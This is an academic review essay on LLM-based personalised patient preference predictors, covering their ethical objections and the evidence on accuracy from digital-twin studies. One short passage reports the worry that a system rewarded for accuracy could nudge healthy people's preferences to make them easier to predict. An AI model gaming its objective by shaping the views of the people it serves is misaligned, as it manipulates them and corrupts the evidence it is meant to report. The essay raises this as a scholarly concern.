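Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if S's messages contain relevant evidence, such as a remark about a relative on life support, her family would do better to read it themselves. Fine-tuning discards whom she was writing to, when she wrote, and whether she was joking. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model relies on its general training. It might predict refusal because S ordered Chinese takeaways and watched horror films, and people who do both tend to refuse life support. The P4 would then work much like a PPP, but the family might believe that the answer came from S. The same argument is also an objection to weighting documents by extra training passes, since anyone who already knows which documents matter can read them.

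Marchegiani's alternative is a "Patient Preference Retriever", which would search the patient's files and show the family relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context.

The dilemma is weaker when the evidence is scattered. S may have written forty messages about her faith, her dislike of depending on others and her patience with long odds, but no single message would settle the question. A model might combine them better than a grieving husband could, although nobody has shown that fine-tuning does this well.

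Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the published criticisms together in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, and one of their examples supports retrieving documents. They imagine a P4 that justifies a prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man named John described a friend's father after a stroke and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. A fine-tuned model keeps no reliable record of which document shaped an answer, so the P4 would have to look up the email. A P4 that combined fine-tuning with a search of the patient's files would avoid much of Marchegiani's criticism.

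Other critics object that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, for example, think that respecting S requires understanding her personal reasoning, which comes from sharing a life and a history with her. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a double standard. If S had recently told her husband that she would refuse tube feeding, doctors would accept his report even if he did not know why she felt that way. Many patients cannot explain their own preferences either.

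The reply shows that a surrogate can respect S's wishes without understanding them. But in the example S has stated her wish, and her husband only passes it on. A P4 usually has to infer a wish she never stated, and then her reasons matter. Suppose S once wrote that she would hate to end up "on machines". The remark hardly applies to a vegetative state if she feared pain, since doctors believe patients in that state feel none, but it applies fully if she feared being a burden to her parents. To predict well in a new situation, the model has to distinguish between these reasons, though it does not need to appreciate them as a person would.

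### Wishes about how others decide

In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) argues that patients also care how others reach decisions about them. His example is Adam, who has not spoken to his mother for years and strongly wants her to have no say in his care. After Adam has a severe brain haemorrhage, only his mother correctly believes that he would refuse life support. If the doctors exclude her as he wished, they give him life support he would have refused. If they use a PPP and it predicts his refusal, they can treat him as he would have chosen, but perhaps by a method he would have rejected. Mainz sees no general reason to put the treatment preference first.

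*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people. If a car accident left them incapacitated, 78.9% would want a PPP to help with decisions and 15.2% would not. Mainz denies that majority support justifies using a predictor by default. Doctors could try to predict whether a patient belongs to the minority who object, but the best tool for that might be the predictor itself. The patient might object to that use too, which threatens an infinite regress.

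Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 should be voluntary. People could decline it, exclude sources such as social media, or answer questionnaires so that the model relied less on guesswork. This is a good answer for people who make these choices, but most people never complete an advance directive, and those who have not are the patients who most need a P4. They are also unlikely to have recorded an objection to one. S is one of these patients. She never heard of the opt-out, so her not using it does not show that she agreed.

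As Mainz accepts, the objection applies equally to human surrogates, since S never agreed to her husband's guesswork either. The regress is also less serious than it looks, because her family can consider, without using a P4, whether she would have minded one. Mainz himself recommends going ahead with preference prediction while looking for better ways to respect process preferences.

### Prediction and self-determination

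In *It is not about autonomy*, Marco Annoni (2024) argues that a P4 cannot respect the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide, even if every prediction is correct, because giving patients the "right" treatment does not amount to letting them choose it. Annoni still thinks P4s could be worth developing because they might honour a patient's unique identity and relieve surrogates of some of their burden.

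In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) set out Annoni's main argument in two steps. If acting on someone's presumed values counts as respecting her autonomy when she is incapacitated, it must also count when she is competent. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo because she would probably approve, which is plainly wrong.

They reply that a competent patient's current choice takes priority, and that deception bypasses it. S has no current choice to bypass, so her doctors must look to other expressions of her autonomy, first any advance directive, then her values. They add that Annoni's standard of explicit, specific, first-person consent would rule out many accepted practices, including broad consent to the use of tissue samples in research, emergency treatment of unconscious patients and repeat prescriptions. They think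 respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that following S's values respects it less than following her decision would, but more than relying only on other people's view of her interests.

The reply defeats the placebo argument, but the list of accepted practices helps less. A person who gives broad consent or accepts a long-term prescription has made a decision, even if a vague one. Doctors can justify emergency treatment by the patient's interests without claiming to know her will. Funer and Hempeler explain the difference with a point from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. An advance directive is evidence of what a patient wants, but it is also an act by which she settles what others may do, whereas a prediction is only evidence, however accurate it is.

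Part of the disagreement is about the word "autonomy". *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of German physicians, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which requires a person to make her own decision, from autonomy as authenticity, which requires decisions to fit her preferences. Neither a P4 nor her husband can give S sovereignty. A P4 might help with authenticity, and if that is what autonomy means, the 2025 reply succeeds. The distinction also affects how much weight a prediction should have. A directive from S could bind her doctors, whereas a prediction should give way to better evidence, such as a letter her husband finds in a drawer.

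Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest using a P4 to draft an advance directive while the person can still read, correct and approve it, which would turn the prediction into the person's own decision. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. It answers Annoni's objection better than their theoretical reply does, though it comes too late to help S.

### The actual choice or the fitting one

Ben Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values and fundamental commitments. These can differ if, for example, a patient has refused intravenous drugs all her life because of a morbid fear of needles, although she wanted to live and valued what the drugs could do. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that surrogates should not refuse the drugs for her because of this fear. The P4 should predict her deeper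 preferences rather than choices driven by irrational fear, weakness of will or passing emotion.

This is a considerable concession, because the original paper described substituted judgment as choosing what the patient would choose if she were able. By that definition, an accurate P4 should predict that she would refuse the needle, and her doctors should withhold the drugs. The P4 is now supposed to recommend treatment that she would have turned down.

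The needle case makes the change look attractive, because people with phobias often want to lose them and an unconscious patient will not feel the fear. Other cases are harder. A Jehovah's Witness may appear to a doctor to refuse blood out of fear of her congregation, while she regards the refusal as her deepest commitment. Someone has to decide which of her motives count as values and which as obstacles. The more freely the designers make that decision, the closer the P4 comes to judging what is good for her.

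The concession also makes predictions harder to check. Researchers can test a predictor of choices by asking competent people what they would choose in a described situation and comparing their answers with its predictions. Suppose S had taken part in such a test and refused tube feeding, while her model predicted acceptance because of her religious values. The prediction is wrong if the target is her choice. But if the target is her values, the model's developers can say that she answered out of fear and that the prediction fits her values better than her answer does, and they could defend almost any error in the same way.

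Researchers could limit this problem by specifying before the test which obstacles to discount, such as a diagnosed phobia. Afterwards, they could show participants the model's answer and ask whether, on reflection, they accept it as truer to their values. Developers could then no longer explain away every failure, though participants might still defer to a persuasive model.

### Consent and privacy

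Ideally, S would have given permission in advance and said which data the model could use. Her right to privacy includes a right to share her own data, and Earp and colleagues would honour a request to leave some of it out, such as old posts that no longer reflect her views. For patients who gave no permission, they list four options: ask a surrogate for permission, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or do without a P4. In 2024 they did not choose among these, and said only that early use should follow existing law and ethical standards. By 2026 they wanted early use only with explicit consent for each type of data, from the patient or a proxy.

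Proxy permission works poorly in a divided family. If the law makes S's husband her surrogate, he could include her messages to him and exclude those to her mother, thereby choosing the evidence in a dispute he is part of. A fair procedure would need someone outside the family to decide what goes in, or a rule that both sides see what went in. Neither S's permission nor her husband's can fully cover a mailbox in which half the words belong to other people.

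Public data avoid some of these problems but may mislead, because many people post a flattering version of their lives. Earp and colleagues reply that some people are more honest online than face to face, and that people also give socially acceptable answers when planning their care with a doctor. Both points are fair, though the conversation with a doctor is at least about the patient's care.

Developers could keep the data away from technology companies by running an open model on a local computer, or a hospital could use a secure service built for the purpose. Local storage protects S from outsiders, but her relatives could still ask the model about her marriage as well as about feeding tubes. A system that answered only treatment questions and recorded each query would protect her better.

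### Predicting for children

Substituted judgment assumes that the patient was once autonomous, but young children have never been autonomous and most adolescents have been only partly so. Wilkinson and colleagues consider a paediatric version of the P4, the P5, which would predict what a child will want in the future.

Their example is Hannah, aged 12, whose heart is failing because of chemotherapy for leukaemia. Without a transplant she will probably die within months, but she refuses one and wants to go home. The example draws on the case of Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a transplant, then later changed her mind and had the operation. At 18 she said she was glad she had done so.

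Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish what the future Hannah would choose if she could come back and decide now from whether she will later endorse or regret the decision that others made. Evidence from adults mostly concerns endorsement, and the treatment itself may shape their answers. Some choices reinforce themselves because a young person builds an identity around them, while others lead to regret whichever option is chosen. The evidence is also one-sided because children who die after refusing treatment cannot later report whether they regret it.

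Some predictions might still be usable despite these difficulties, but Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that predicted future preferences cannot, in principle, ground substituted judgement. S had a stake in what would happen to her after she lost capacity, so her earlier wishes have a claim to govern her care. The adult Hannah does not yet exist, and may never exist if Hannah refuses the transplant, so she has no comparable authority over the child. Predicted preferences can still inform a judgement about the child's best interests, or give an adolescent something to think about before she decides.

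The P5 would be most useful for adolescents who lack full capacity now but should gain it later. Very young children have revealed too little about the values they will hold, and patients who will never gain capacity will have no autonomous preferences to predict. If an adolescent already has full capacity, many would say she has the same right as an adult to make a choice she will regret, though courts have sometimes overruled such adolescents when they refused treatment.

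Even with a reliable P5, it would be unclear which future self should count. Hannah Jones might think one thing at 18 and another at 40, and the authors suggest looking for values that stay stable over time. How adults respond to her refusal may also affect her later views. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that Hannah may have felt free to change her mind because her doctors had let her refuse, and that she might have remained opposed if they had forced the operation on her.

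## Whether the predictions would be good enough to use

S's family can only guess what she would have wanted, and a P4 is worth having if its predictions are more accurate than their guess or help them make a better one. Earp and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that surrogates identify a patient's wishes at a rate "only slightly greater than chance", and that a P4 would therefore need to be only somewhat more accurate than that.

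### How often families are right

One of the three works they cite for this claim gives a much higher figure. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' treatment choices in hypothetical situations with their surrogates' predictions. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. The other two works concern consent to research, not treatment.

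Random guessing between two possible answers is right half the time, so 68% is well above chance. A model that was right 60% of the time would meet the standard in the P4 paper but do worse than the average surrogate.

If 65% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicted refusal would be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. A husband or wife who is right 68% of the time does only slightly better. But a P4 has to beat the same rule, and many reports of high accuracy are less impressive when compared with it.

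### Testing a prediction that nobody can confirm

S cannot say whether a prediction about her is right. If her doctors stop feeding her, she will die without confirming it. Even if she recovered, her illness might have changed her views. Earp and colleagues accept in their 2026 reply to critics that these problems affect every method, including asking the family.

Researchers would compare how well relatives, a P4 and other tools predict competent people's answers to hypothetical scenarios. They could also study people who are close to losing capacity, using only earlier data to predict the wishes these people express shortly before they lose it. They would ask those who recover whether the predictions were right.

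Tests of this kind can rank predictors fairly if all of them answer the same questions about the same people, but they cannot show how many of those people would give the same answers if they were really ill. Suppose a healthy man says he would refuse a ventilator, but his wife, who has watched him adapt to every earlier setback, predicts that he would accept one. Her prediction would count as wrong, and a model that repeated his stated view would count as right, even though he might well accept the ventilator once he was in hospital.

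### A Swiss prototype

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had argued that a P4 could not respect a patient's personal reasoning, later helped to build the nearest thing to one. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health, ageing and retirement to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a personalised model used richer information about individual preferences. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had used every fifth for testing.

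The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. The comparison with partners matters more than the small lead over the 68% in the 2006 review, because the partners and models were predicting the same answers, whereas the studies in that review covered different people and treatments.

The headline figure does not show how much the personal information added. Even the demographic model predicted more accurately than the partners did, so the study supports the older PPP at least as well as the P4. The study also covers only one decision, and a model that predicts wishes about resuscitation may be poor at predicting whether S would want years of tube feeding.

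The prototype was not a fine-tuned LLM. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed a P4 of the kind they propose, though some of them were working on one. They also had a forthcoming study on how accurate a P4 would have to be before patients and relatives would use it. They cite an experiment by Nolan and colleagues in which LLMs produced medically reasonable recommendations from simulated clinical notes and profiles of patients' values, though a medically reasonable recommendation may not be what a particular patient would have chosen.

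### What "85% accuracy" means

Earp and colleagues rely heavily on a simulation of 1,052 US adults as evidence that an LLM could predict one person's preferences. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. They then put the transcript into an LLM's prompt and had the LLM answer questions as that participant would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported a score of 85%. A later revision used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

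The 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' agreement with themselves. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later. The participants' two sets of answers agreed about 80% of the time, which means the model matched roughly 68% of the participants' answers (85% of 80%).

The table applies the same conversion to the revised results. The last column divides each accuracy by the participants' self-agreement of 79.5%.

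| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic data | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that ignores the individual and always gives the most common answer scores 75% on the adjusted scale, so a score of 85% is a modest improvement.

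Earp and colleagues explain the adjustment correctly at one point, but then compare an adjusted score with an unadjusted one when they write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates. If patients repeated their own treatment choices 80% of the time, adjusting the surrogates' 68% in the same way would also give 85%, and the model would have no advantage. Marchegiani also treats the figure as unadjusted accuracy, giving it as 84%, but uses it to argue against the P4.

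Even the unadjusted figures are hard to compare, because many survey questions had more than two possible answers and none asked participants to choose a treatment for themselves. Still, always guessing the most common answer gives one level of accuracy, and participants' consistency with their own earlier answers gives a higher one. With both the interview and the survey answers, the model got two-thirds of the way from the first to the second. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might be enough. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries also lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model was evidently using what people said more than how they said it, which is encouraging for a tool meant to predict choices.

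The study also bears on Marchegiani's argument that a P4 is either unhelpful or unnecessary. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, but a search for passages about supervisors would miss this. A P4 could improve most on a search tool by drawing such inferences from indirect evidence, although relatives could often do the same if someone showed them the right passage.

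Marchegiani objects that Park and colleagues prompted their model, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned, and she expects fine-tuning to do worse. In the revised study, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a smaller open model from 69.0% to 75.2%. But the researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test. That training resembles the version of the P4 that starts from population data, and the result does not show whether training on one patient's emails would help.

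The results were less encouraging for five economic games in which participants could win real money. Interviews and surveys helped to predict what else people would say, but did not improve predictions of how they played. With both sources, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 from demographic data and 0.28 from assuming that everyone made the average choice. A decision about life support is very different from both a money game and a survey question about confidence in Congress.

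### Twins that resemble the average person

A predictor can be accurate for most people but useless for unusual ones. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested for this with 125 Facebook users in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026). They gave four LLMs each user's posts, had the models complete a personality questionnaire as that user, and compared the results with the user's real scores. They also ran the models without any posts.

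Including users' posts improved the predictions only in some cases. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.58 without the posts and 0.50 with them. Two small, openly available models had an error of 0.47 without the posts. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. It mostly predicted that people were fairly open, which was true of most of this sample. Adding more text did not reliably reduce the error.

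These were old models, and the users had written fewer than 900 words each on average, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a long record. Park and colleagues had better results. Their simulations based on demographic data agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the real person (61%), but those based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the real person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Rich, relevant material can therefore move a model away from the average, though a collection of holiday posts may not.

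Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar contrast between overall accuracy and accuracy about individuals. Across 17 tasks, their twins averaged between 68% and 72% accuracy, depending on the model. But on single questions, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks it was no better than chance. If one person's twin gave a higher answer than another's, that was therefore weak evidence that the person had done so too.

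The twins were also more sensible than people. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, partly because they see harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing. Only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on the model. A P4 with the same tendency would miss many patients who would refuse a treatment that most doctors consider reasonable. A wrong prediction could harm these patients the most, because their doctors are unlikely to conclude on their own that they would refuse.

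*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a different skill, imitating someone in conversation, with similarly mixed results. Models had to pick a person's real reply from four options, given earlier messages or other material about that person. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time, while the majority vote of human judges was right 66% of the time. Newer models may have closed that gap. Across the whole benchmark, models did relatively well at keeping a person's opinions consistent and badly at recalling facts from the person's past. This weakness in recall is another reason to combine a P4 with a search of the patient's files.

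### Wording the question and choosing the data

S's parents might ask a P4 whether she would want to be "starved", while her husband might ask whether she would want to be "kept alive by a tube". Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (2024), points out that even the politeness or punctuation of a prompt can change an LLM's answer. Someone would have to find wordings that get the model's best prediction and show that they work across many kinds of cases. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues add that researchers do not yet agree on how to evaluate such models.

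Earp and colleagues reply that the wording of a question also affects people's answers. They propose systematic testing of prompts, training for the staff who write them, and techniques such as combining the answers to several versions of a question. Combining answers would reduce random variation, and how much the answers varied would also be informative. If ten neutral wordings produced six refusals and four acceptances, the family should see that split, not just the word "refuse".

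The reply does not fully answer Sharadin's further point that fine-tuning can change which prompts work. A P4 would be a separately fine-tuned model for each patient, so a prompt that researchers had validated on a thousand other patients' models might fail on S's. A single shared model that reads each patient's material in its prompt, as in the study by Park and colleagues, would be much easier to test.

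Sharadin also doubts that we should expect a system trained to predict the next word to predict medical wishes. Climate models make predictions too, but no amount of data would enable them to predict what a patient wants. Sharadin's comparison is too pessimistic, because the simulation studies show that LLMs can predict many of a person's attitudes from what the person has said. But the results on the economic games were poor, so predictions of medical choices still need to be tested separately.

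He is more worried about systems rewarded for accuracy, since they can improve their score by making people's preferences easier to predict. This could not happen to S, who is unconscious, but it could happen to a healthy person if a P4 regularly suggested answers for their advance directive and the person came to adopt those suggestions.

Critics also doubt that social media posts reveal much about medical wishes. Nada Gligorov and Pierce Randall, for example, note that fear of other people's judgement affects what people say in public. Part of the 2026 reply is that posting habits, such as how often someone shares personal material, may help to identify users who express themselves candidly online. But even from a candid post about a camping trip, a doctor would learn little about whether the writer would want tube feeding. In one of Zhang and Ma's experiments, the information most relevant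 to personality predicted people's answers to personality questions almost as well as all the information the researchers had. Developers of a P4 would probably gain more from a short set of questions about illness, dependence and risk than from a decade of posts.

### Advance directives and the cost of a P4

Heidi Mertes objects that if someone is willing to answer such questions, a doctor could simply help them write an advance directive. She compares the directive to a "simple hammer" that would do the job more efficiently. Sharadin would go further and require people to complete a directive before they receive publicly subsidised care, except in emergencies.

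Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, who found no evidence that advance care planning affects end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Directives can also be out of date or fail to cover the situation that arises.

The reply is a strong argument against hospitals just handing out more forms, but a weaker one for the P4, because the most useful P4 would need much of the same cooperation from patients. The P4 would also face some of the same problems as directives, since doctors who do not find or follow a signed document may not consult a model either. Its real advantage is that it could apply a person's answers to a situation nobody had foreseen. Sharadin's requirement would produce more directives, but many people would tick boxes to get their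 appointment, and doctors would then have to treat those ticks as considered wishes.

Beyond computing costs, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style list data security, regulation, staff training and the time people would spend creating their twins. Earp and colleagues answer that each use would be cheap once the system existed, and that companies will develop much of the technology anyway for other purposes. The second point applies to the underlying models but not to the medical testing, which would probably have to be repeated whenever a developer replaced the model. Earp and colleagues say they would welcome a formal cost–benefit analysis.

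They also argue that a P4 no more accurate than surrogates could be worthwhile, because it might be faster, draw on more recent information and relieve families of some of the burden. Biller-Andorno and colleagues would demand more of a P4 that people used to challenge surrogates or settle disputes between them. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that, on a choice between two options, a surrogate is right 68% of the time and a P4 70% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated:

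- They agree in 57% of cases, and when they agree they are right 83% of the time (0.476 ÷ 0.572).
- They disagree in the other 43%, and then the P4 is right only 52% of the time (0.224 ÷ 0.428).

A P4 of this quality would be useful as a second opinion, but when its prediction differed from the family's, following it would be little better than tossing a coin. In practice, the family and the model would probably make some of the same errors, because both rely on what most people want, so their agreement would be less reassuring.

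The case for using an imperfect P4 is therefore strongest when a patient has no surrogate, because nobody who knows her can predict her wishes and the alternative may be a doctor's guess. Even then, a P4 should be used only if it predicts better than a simple PPP, which would need far less of her private data.

### Pressure on families and doctors

Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that relatives will find it hard to resist a system that gives a direct, numerical answer to an agonising question. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh adds that a surrogate who disagrees may feel obliged to prove the model wrong. Doctors could also defer to the system. Many of the German physicians surveyed by Benzinger and colleagues feared that AI would neglect the individual patient and be unable to explain its reasoning, though they also thought it might improve objectivity and save time.

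Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional, offer families counselling about what its output means, and leave responsibility for the decision with people. They point out that families and doctors already have to justify their views to each other. A conflicting prediction might even help a surrogate notice that money or fear of loss is influencing the decision. They also imagine an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and finds it easier to take charge with a P4's support. A second opinion can be useful without being final, so a P4 would not necessarily lose its value if doctors had to stay involved, as Christopher Riddle argues it would.

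Making the P4 optional works less well in a divided family. If S's husband wants a prediction and her parents do not, the doctors must side with one of them, and once the husband has seen the result he can hardly argue as if he had not. Two of the proposal's aims are also in tension, because a P4 comforts a surrogate partly by relieving them of some of the decision, and a surrogate who relies on it for comfort is less likely to question it. With the accuracies assumed above, a family that always deferred to the P4 would raise its success rate from 68% to 70% but lose the benefit of an independent check.

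Hospitals could reduce the pressure by asking relatives to write down their own prediction, with reasons, before they see the model's. Hospitals could also show the evidence behind the output and state how often similar predictions have been wrong. Experiments with families could show whether grieving relatives would then weigh the output or simply follow it, and Earp and colleagues agree that this needs testing.
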